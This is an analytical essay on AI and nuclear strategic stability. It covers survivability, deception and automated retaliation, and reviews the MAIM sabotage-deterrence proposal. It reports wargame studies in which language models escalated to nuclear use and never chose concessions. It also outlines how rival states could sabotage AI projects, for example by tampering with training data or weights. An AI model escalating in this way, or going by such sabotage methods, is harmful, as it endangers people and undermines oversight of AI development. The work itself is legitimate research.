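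A state can add warheads more quickly by putting several on each missile it already has. If it put five on each of 200 missiles and only two missiles survived an attack, it would still have ten warheads. But it could also aim 1,000 warheads at its rival's silos in a first strike, instead of 200, which would make waiting more dangerous for the rival.

Sending more submarines to sea avoids some of these problems. Suppose an attacker can destroy every submarine in port and has an even chance of finding each one at sea. Its chance of finding all the submarines at sea is 25% if there are two and about 6% if there are four. Russia and China could make a similar gain on land by keeping some of their mobile missiles on patrol instead of in garrison.

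Patrols are risky because a truck carrying a nuclear missile on public roads can crash or attract thieves, and a submarine at sea is harder to reach with an order to stop. They can also be more dangerous if they begin during a crisis. A rival can get used to routine patrols in peacetime, but if a state suddenly scatters its launchers for the first time, the rival may think the state is preparing to attack and be tempted to strike before the launchers disappear.

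Decoys increase the number of targets without increasing the number of weapons. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have had to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying all the missiles. The Reagan administration dropped the plan in 1981. A decoy cannot launch by mistake, and it gives leaders no reason to hurry. In peacetime, deception is probably the safest response, provided it still works against an attacker with advanced AI.

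### Geist's "fog of war machine"

Edward Geist argues that AI may thicken the "fog of war", the uncertainty that hides an enemy's forces and plans, though many people expect AI to lift it. His reason is that AI can also make military deception more effective. In Lonergan's summary, AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold. According to a summary of Geist's book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), AI could still greatly affect strategic stability even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable.

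The defender has the easier task, since only a few launchers need to survive. AI could help the defender plan launcher movements that show no pattern, or generate radio traffic for units that do not exist. The defender could also train its own image-recognition software and adjust its decoys until the software mistook them for real launchers. Extra sensors might not help the attacker, because the defender could feed them false signals too. Even imperfect deception could deter an attack if the attacker's leaders knew about it and could not tell how much of their intelligence was false.

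A good decoy has to fool radar, infrared sensors and human spies as well as cameras. A wooden truck, for example, may look right in a photograph but give off too little heat. The defender also has to test its decoys against a guess at the attacker's software. If the attacker's AI were far better, it might detect patterns that the defender did not know it was leaving. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for rivals with roughly equal AI, and weaker for the large American or Chinese lead that Pimpale considers.

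Deception may also protect a force without reassuring its owner. An attacker that has seen through the decoys will keep quiet about it, so the defender can't be sure they still work. The same methods could hide preparations for an attack or give false information to a warning system. Rendall and colleagues warn that large-scale deception and propaganda, including by third parties, could add to the risk of miscalculation in a crisis. Geist gives good reason to doubt any adviser who promises a perfect disarming strike, but less reason to expect the threatened government to stay calm.

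### Faster decisions and automatic retaliation

A government that expects its forces to become vulnerable within months has no time to build submarines, but it could change its launch procedures in days. Such changes are the most dangerous countermeasures. Rapid AI progress would therefore be worrying even if slower countermeasures would eventually work.

Launching on warning would keep silo missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but a false alarm could then start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false.

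Suppose that during a crisis a warning system has a 99% chance of detecting a real attack and a 1% chance of giving a false alarm if there is none. The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which leaders have to estimate.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

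A government that comes to believe its rival could disarm it will probably think an attack is more likely. It will then have more reason to believe an alarm from its sensors, even though the sensors have not changed. If it overestimates the chance of an attack, it will also trust the alarm too much.

AI could reduce false alarms by comparing data from more sensors. But even if the chance of a false alarm fell from 1% to 0.1%, an alarm in the top row would be real only about half the time. Officers who come to rely on such a system may also stop questioning it, which researchers call automation bias. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that more experience with AI may make this less likely.

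Leaders can delegate launch authority by giving commanders advance permission to retaliate if an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. To prevent retaliation, the attacker would then have to silence every commander who controls weapons. But each additional commander could misread events. If 20 commanders each had a 0.1% chance of launching wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2%. Leaders can lower the risk by allowing a launch only after a nuclear explosion on their territory, although commanders would need a reliable way to confirm the explosion.

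Automatic retaliation, for which the Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent, would work even if no commander survived or was willing to fire. It would also remove the old doubt about whether anyone would retaliate for cities that were already destroyed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. But a software fault, or a deception by an enemy or a third party, could cause such a system to start a nuclear war that nobody had ordered.

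Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers fully autonomous nuclear systems "not terribly likely", because this is the last decision leaders would want to hand over. Horowitz offers a way to reconcile these views. He tentatively concludes that nuclear states are less likely to integrate AI in ways that could dangerously speed up escalation when they are more confident in their second-strike capability. If so, a state that gets better at finding its rival's launchers also endangers itself, because a rival that is less sure it can strike back is more likely to use AI in these ways.

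### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tested how AI itself behaves in a nuclear crisis. They use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because governments may rely on such models to assess situations and list options even if humans make the final decision. In an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

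Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games among OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, as the leader of a fictional nuclear power loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The action didn't have to match the announced intention, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had moved. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear-level moves had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

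In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. This may overstate nuclear use, because two of the actions above that level are threats to attack cities. No player chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident turned into all-out war. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one.

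The rules probably explain much of this escalation. Players gained ground by escalating further than their opponents, and the strongest nuclear threats had their full effect on territory only after a player had used nuclear weapons. In one scenario, Payne told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Wohlstetter's gunfighters are in the same situation, so an attack in that scenario reveals little about how a model would treat a rival with a secure second strike. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

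*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Nuclear threats and use together averaged 31% of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The researchers do not call this difference a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

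They also asked each question five times, with the options in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the opposite extreme from mutual deterrence, where a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Nine models each advised a nuclear state on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The prompt did not mention victims. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

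GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, where launching meant winning with no downside, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of those without one. These results suggest that the rules and setting affect the model's choices at least as much as any fixed attitude it may have to nuclear weapons.

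The experiments can't show how often a real government would use nuclear weapons, because real leaders can die in the wars they start and have allies, rivals at home and subordinates who may object. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it had no nuclear options. History is also a weak test. Payne notes that the record covers only about 80 years without nuclear use in a great-power crisis, so nobody knows how leaders would behave under greater pressure.

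The experiments are better evidence of the risks of using models as advisers. A model might recommend a nuclear threat to one officer but not to another who asks the same question. If each asks only once and they don't compare answers, each could mistake a chance result for considered advice.

### Treaties and pledges

The New START treaty, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, expired in February 2026. It had also provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty no longer prevents either state from adding warheads if it fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each government also has less reliable information about the other's forces, which makes exaggerated fears harder to correct.

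Governments have mostly responded to AI by promising that humans will control nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records further statements from 2026. In February, India's foreign secretary said that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In May, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Russia reported that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

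Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have now made some such statement. North Korea has a small arsenal and powerful enemies, so by Horowitz's reasoning it has one of the strongest motives to automate.

The pledges are also vague. The United States defines a human as "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise a weapon's targets, and "on the loop" if a person can only step in to stop it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that each country has its own understanding of human control. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states had not agreed on definitions as of July 2026 and were not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

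Even read strictly, the pledges rule out only a launch that no human has approved, which leaves most of the dangerous responses available. They would still permit a launch ordered by a president with a few minutes to act on an AI-generated warning, or by a commander with delegated authority. New Paradigms Forum therefore regards Biden and Xi's statement as an easy one to make, and Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's plan for a faster, more automated command network, which includes integrating nuclear command and communications.

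A stricter agreement would be hard to enforce, because states can count silos by satellite but cannot see what software runs in a rival's command post. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recognises this difficulty and recommends that states limit themselves. For example, a government could keep AI out of the final assessment of an attack without waiting for its rivals to agree. This would make its own mistakes less likely, but its rivals could not verify the restriction.

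## What does the mutual assured AI malfunction proposal claim?

More submarines or better decoys would help protect a nuclear state against weapons that a rival's AI had helped design. The state could also try to stop the rival from building the AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) developed this second idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google for ten years; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argued that if any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They named this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

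*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as one of three parts of its plan. The others are keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and rogue states, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. States would therefore go on competing in AI, and MAIM would be meant to deter only the projects that could end the competition for good.

### The argument in four steps

The argument for MAIM has four premises:

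1. A state that builds superintelligence threatens the survival of its rivals, whether or not it keeps control of it.
2. Rivals will therefore try to disable such a project before it succeeds.
3. They are able to do so.
4. States that expect this will hold back.

A state with a superintelligence might use it to disarm or dominate everyone else if it kept control, and would endanger every country, including itself, if it lost control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* concludes that rivals have reason to threaten sabotage in either case, so a government does not have to decide whether people can control superintelligence before opposing a rival's project.

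A state might also keep control of its superintelligence and use it peacefully. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an American promise to do so would not reassure Russia, for example. This seems right, since even a sincere promise may not bind a later government.

The two dangers give governments different motives, however. A state that fears domination has reason to sabotage its rival's project while continuing its own, whereas one that fears a loss of control should worry about every such project, including its own. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the risk of losing control to alarm even allies of the state running the project. A government sure it would lose control would have reason to stop even without a threat from abroad.

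As evidence that rivals would act, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They assume that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. There is some evidence that Chinese officials are worried. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a risk to infrastructure is much less serious than a threat to national survival.

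The best-known critique came in April 2025 from Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers linked to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that a government would have to know that a rival was about to dominate it and be willing to risk war. Most governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that MAD would have sounded absurd to people in 1930. Norms may well adapt, but this does not show that they would do so before a rival's project succeeded. A leader would also still have to order any attack that military hackers had prepared.

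The claim that states can disable a rival's project depends on how companies build AI now. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, security at most AI companies is also remarkably lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This could all change if developers were willing to pay for better protection.

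Finally, the proposal claims that the threat of sabotage would lead states to hold back. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the threat alone could be enough to deter a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM would slow both sides, whereas in an ordinary race each side tries to slow only the other. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on protection and has reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This claim is more modest than the original, since a rival that does both may still be racing.

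### From spying to wider war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious steps that a state could take against a rival's project:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. Covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or hackers might quietly degrade the training so that the finished system performs badly.
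3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks". They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and in a set of questions and answers they deny advocating attacks.

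The threat of physical attack still matters to the argument, because without it a developer that had learned to keep out hackers and spies would have little to fear. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The hope of keeping maiming attacks quiet and limited therefore depends on AI projects remaining easy to penetrate.

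### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default. They think sabotage is so easy that states seeking dominance must expect it, and that no treaty is needed as long as governments recognise their situation. The normative claim is that states should maintain and strengthen this arrangement. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm promoted the paper by saying that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

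Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper doesn't clearly separate its descriptive claim from its normative one. A defender of the paper, commenting below their essay, agreed that it could have been clearer. According to the commenter, the descriptive claim is that states can cripple large AI projects today and would have reason to if a rival's lead became large. The normative claim is that states should preserve this vulnerability even if technology makes it easier to hide or protect a project.

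American policy fits poorly with the idea that fear of sabotage already holds states back. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a highly critical opinion piece, reports that an executive order of November 2025 described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It also reports that when a journalist asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said the country was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins".

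Supporters of MAIM can reply that neither a slogan nor ordinary AI research is the kind of bid for dominance that they expect rivals to sabotage. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the descriptive claim hard to test, because until a state can make such a bid, nobody can tell whether it is holding back from fear or isn't ready.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks the present competition is closer to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. He sees no reason to expect stability, because the United States believes it is slightly ahead and China cannot ease off without losing. In a working MAIM regime, both states would back down, since each would expect its AI project to be disabled before it could win.

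For the regime to last, Hendrycks and colleagues think states must look after it. They propose that states should:

- make the escalation ladder clear, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war;
- keep large numbers of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats might not deter;
- develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that nobody needs to use missiles;
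- build large data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people;
- separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, with inspections to check;
- develop AI inspectors that could confirm that a project is following the rules without revealing its secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. This resembles the restraint in the ABM Treaty, except that states would leave AI projects exposed instead of cities. Hendrycks and Khoja say minimal versions of MAIM need no new treaty, but more stable versions include verification and enforcement. Agreeing on red lines and checking compliance is a large problem in itself, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) treats it as harder than the proposal allows for.

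Hendrycks and Khoja intend the standoff to be temporary. They want it to hold "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability is easier to verify. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to get there, because it gives states a strong reason to allow inspections that they would otherwise be unlikely to accept.

Critics also question whether governments should want this kind of deterrence. Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their reply is strong if the target is seeking dominance, but that may be hard to establish, because a project meant for medicine and one meant for conquest might use the same data centres and, for a long time, the same methods.

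Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the United States should accept the arrangement, because it would freeze the current balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They describe an alternative in which a government promises massive retaliation for any maiming attack, protects its projects heavily and hides its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines and escalation. A leading state that chose this course would undermine the vulnerability that MAIM needs, so the regime depends more on the leader's consent than the word "default" suggests.

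### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival even if the rival controls it. This assumes that the rival's AI is far more capable than the state's own. If both had similar systems, neither could easily dominate the other. They expect such a gap to come from an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. If a recursion made progress ten times faster, a state could fit a decade of AI development into a year. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all its rivals.

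Wildeford and Delaney gave several reasons to doubt this. AI had improved gradually between 2022 and 2025, and they put China only about six months behind the United States. China could probably steal an American model's weights and stay competitive even if its own developers fell behind. Nuclear states could also protect their weapons well enough to retaliate, whoever led in AI.

Estimates from 2026 suggest that the gap has changed little. Pimpale put it at about seven months. In September 2026 Kluth described Trump as believing that the United States was ahead "by a nose", and China as slightly behind. None of these estimates is precise, and a company may have a much better model than the one it has released.

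In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a leap that left rivals far behind. They noted that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. The companies' plans are good evidence that they will try to automate AI research but weaker evidence that they will succeed, especially since developers have reasons to promise investors rapid progress.

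A small lead in time can produce a large lead in ability. Suppose two states follow the same path, one behind the other, and each begins a recursion once its AI is good enough. The leader progresses faster while the follower is still waiting to begin. Using invented speeds, the table shows the leader's advantage when the follower starts its own recursion, measured by how long the same progress would take at the ordinary pace.

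| Follower's delay | Ordinary speed | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 1 year 9 months | 5 years 10 months |
| 12 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |

If the follower is seven months behind and progress becomes ten times faster, the leader would be almost six years ahead at today's pace. Evidence that the United States and China are only months apart therefore does not rule out a large gap later. The row with a one-month delay shows how much theft could help the follower, if it had enough chips to run the stolen model on a similar scale. The commenter who defended the paper suggested that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it also reduces the leader's advantage.

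But the advantage lasts only if the faster progress does. Suppose the leader's recursion runs at ten times the ordinary speed for three months and then slows to the ordinary pace, perhaps because the AI researchers need more computing power for their experiments. A follower seven months behind would begin its own recursion in the seventh month and, if it made the same gains, would be seven months behind again by the tenth. The leader would have had less than a year to turn better AI into a lasting military advantage, whereas Pimpale allowed two to five years just to build the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike. A decisive advantage would probably require a much longer recursion, weapons that are quicker to make, or an attack that stopped the follower from catching up.

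Hendrycks and Khoja's answers to different critics are also in some tension. David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years. A leader seven months ahead would finish a six-month recursion before its rival began, but would be less than a third of the way through a two-year recursion at a steady pace. A slower recursion therefore gives rivals more time to sabotage it but less reason to, because it produces a smaller gap. Both answers can be right if a recursion is slow enough to disrupt but fast enough to create a dangerous lead, which is plausible but a narrower claim than either answer alone.

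A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead might sabotage it even if the lead would never have come. Delaney's 70% estimate was for the chance that China would expect to be disempowered, not the chance that it would be. So the dispute over leads is partly about what governments will believe. On the evidence so far, a government could reasonably fear that a recursion would leave it defenceless, but it could not be confident enough for sabotage to be an easy decision. A government that fears a loss of control has a reason to act regardless of the size of the lead.

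### How MAIM differs from MAD

Despite their similar names, MAIM and MAD work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival sees as an imminent threat to its survival |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response destroys | Cities and much of the attacker's society | A training run, chips or a data centre, unless the conflict spreads |
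| What must stay exposed | Each side's people | Each side's AI projects |
| Whether the responding state must know who attacked it | Yes | No, because it responds to a project and not to an attack |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war, with no end date | No destabilising superintelligence for some years |

MAD deters a rival from using nuclear weapons but allows it to own them, whereas MAIM is meant to deter a rival from building the dangerous system at all. This makes MAIM closer to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this "preemption", but sabotage of this kind is mostly preventive, since the rival may have no plan to attack. The original paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is inconsistent on this point, describing preventive sabotage in the abstract and a retaliatory response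 in the conclusion.

MAD deters by punishment, while the lower rungs of MAIM deter mainly by denial, because sabotage makes the bid for dominance fail. A nuclear state can deter its rival even if only a few of its missiles survive, but a state that relies on sabotage may have to stop every dangerous project. If a rival has three projects and the saboteur has a 90% chance of disabling each, independently of the others, its chance of disabling all three is only 73%. In this respect the saboteur is like a nuclear attacker trying to find every launcher, although delaying the projects might be enough for its purposes.

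Wildeford and Delaney made the most systematic case that the comparison with MAD fails. They list seven features that make MAD work and judge that MAIM lacks four of them: an attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming, the victim can tell who launched it, and both sides understand the whole arrangement. They consider it uncertain whether MAIM has the other three: the victim's weapons are likely to survive, its retaliation is likely to succeed, and the weapons do not escape human control by themselves.

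Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their argument never rested on MAD. They call the comparison "pedagogical" and base the case for MAIM on features of AI itself. They add that MAD has worked even though its assumptions have not fully held in practice. They think it is a mistake to ask whether the means of retaliation would survive, since MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

They are right about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney's worry about attribution applies to attacks carried out by AI, such as a swarm of autonomous weapons with no clear owner. Under MAIM, the saboteur chooses the target and knows whose project it is. The commenter who defended the paper made the same point, and added that sabotaging one state's project would not generally stop that state from sabotaging its rival's.

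Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it. That holds only if developers know that sabotage has happened, so the maiming attacks that are hardest to detect may deter least. If hackers spoil a training run and the engineers blame a software fault, the attack delays the project, but its owners learn nothing about the risk of trying again.

The objections about visibility, clear lines and the chance of success still apply without the comparison, because Abecassis's seven conditions impose much the same requirements on any deterrent threat.

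### The "threat of sabotage" regime

States might arrive at something like MAIM without adopting the proposal. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this regime, countries keep AI capabilities low by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. Barnett and Scher model the regime on MAIM and agree that it may arise by default, but they are unsure how likely or stable it would be.

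Barnett and Scher, who compared the risks of four possible futures, describe a regime that differs from MAIM mainly in what it would restrain and what they want to follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to compete hard in AI while avoiding bids for dominance, whereas the threats in Barnett and Scher's regime hold down AI capabilities more generally. Barnett and Scher would like the regime to give way to an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI everywhere, and then to an international halt.

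| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad political order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to lead in AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and their institute strongly favours a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably object to the high rating for war, since they argue that a race for superintelligence invites conflict with or without MAIM. The table partly supports them, because it gives the same rating for war to an American project that races for dominance.

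Barnett and Scher also think the regime would leave a danger of states losing control of superintelligence, which MAIM's supporters hope to reduce. Even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Fear of domination would then no longer restrain them, so the regime would depend on each government taking the danger of losing control seriously.

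Barnett and Scher argue that stability depends on "breakout time", the time a country would need to move secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Its rivals must be able to detect and stop the attempt within that time. If detection took three months and sabotage another two, for example, a breakout time of four months would be too short. States could make detection easier by allowing more monitoring, or lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories. They might even have to delete their most capable models, since AI that can automate AI research could make breakout very quick. With enough of these changes, the regime would resemble the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher prefer.

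The regime would also need security at AI companies to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch AI projects and, if necessary, sabotage them. A government with that much access might also be able to steal the model, and would then have to choose between disabling its rival's project and copying it.

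## Can sabotage stop an advanced AI project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so exposed to sabotage that a state bidding for dominance must expect its rivals to disable its project. David Abecassis, in MIRI's essay on MAIM, argues that sabotage would probably only slow such a state down.

An AI project needs chips, buildings, electricity, the model's weights, and the knowledge of its staff. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but developers save copies of the weights during training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good copy. The staff will also remember which methods worked, so even if an attacker destroyed every copy of the weights, they could train a new model once they had enough chips.

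Delay may still be enough for a saboteur that only wants to keep up. If an attack every 90 days wipes out 30 days of progress, the project moves at two-thirds of its normal speed. A rival seven months behind would catch up in 21 months if it suffered no sabotage itself. If the two sides sabotaged each other equally, both would slow down and the leader would stay ahead. To stop a project altogether, the saboteur would have to destroy progress as fast as the developers made it.

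In tabletop exercises, people play the parts of governments in an imagined crisis. In those Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Even unrestricted cyberwar or missile strikes had not halted AI development in any game he had seen, though he admits the sample was small. The outcomes also depend on what the organisers and players already believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of what it would do in practice.

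No government has acknowledged sabotaging a leading AI project, so the delays in the table are rough judgements based on how such projects work and on attacks against other targets.

| Route | Likely delay | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders and covert interference with training | Days if the developers notice quickly, months if they don't | Earlier copies of the weights, chips, knowledge |
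| Open cyberattack | Days to months | Saved weights, most chips, knowledge |
| Physical attack on a data centre or its power supply | Months to more than a year at that site | Weights stored elsewhere, knowledge, capacity at other sites |
| Pressure on the chip supply | None at first, then months or years | Everything already installed |

### Insiders and covert interference

Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers struggle to predict how a training run will turn out even when nothing is wrong, so a disappointing model may not arouse suspicion. An insider helping the saboteur might work at a chip factory instead of the AI company.

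AI companies are poorly prepared for sabotage by states. *Against racing to AGI* refers to a five-level security scale, on which a company at level five can hold off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. According to the paper, quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to raise them to level four or five.

This is good evidence that a state could get in, but weaker evidence that it could do lasting harm unnoticed. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during the main phase of training. They would probably notice damage serious enough to ruin the model, and damage too small for them to detect may not matter much. An exception would be damage to an ability they did not test until later.

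The delay therefore depends mostly on when the developers notice. For example, sabotage might begin on day 20 of a 100-day training run in which the developers save a copy of the model every day. They lose about a day of work if they notice on day 21, 40 days if they notice on day 60, and 80 days if they notice only when the run is over. They also need time to find out what happened and which copies they can trust.

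Both sides of the argument cite Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010. It was one of the most sophisticated cyberattacks ever discovered, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as a model of covert sabotage. Abecassis replies that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Some officials in the Obama administration believed that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but sceptics pointed out that Iran's enrichment soon recovered.

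Abecassis thinks an attack of this kind on AI chips would do no better. He argues that a project may use several types of hardware, run by different organisations, and that operators who saw machines failing could cut the power before the damage spread. The argument about varied hardware is weaker for the largest training runs, which usually rely on thousands of very similar chips. Cutting the power could limit the damage at any site whose staff notice in time, but it would also stop the training.

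### Open cyberattacks

An attacker that doesn't mind being noticed can try to shut down a data centre, for example by disrupting its cooling or electricity. If the chips survive, training can resume from a saved copy once the operators restore service. The attack therefore delays the project by roughly the time it takes to repair the site and remove the intruders.

Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. *Against racing to AGI* observes that very few have had a major effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. In late July 2026, for example, during the war between the United States and Iran, hackers attacked more than 100 American water systems. According to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*, American officials think Iran-linked groups were most likely responsible. Some utilities had to intervene by hand or advise people to boil their water, but none of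 the attacks is known to have made drinking water unsafe. The same officials generally consider oil and gas systems harder to penetrate.

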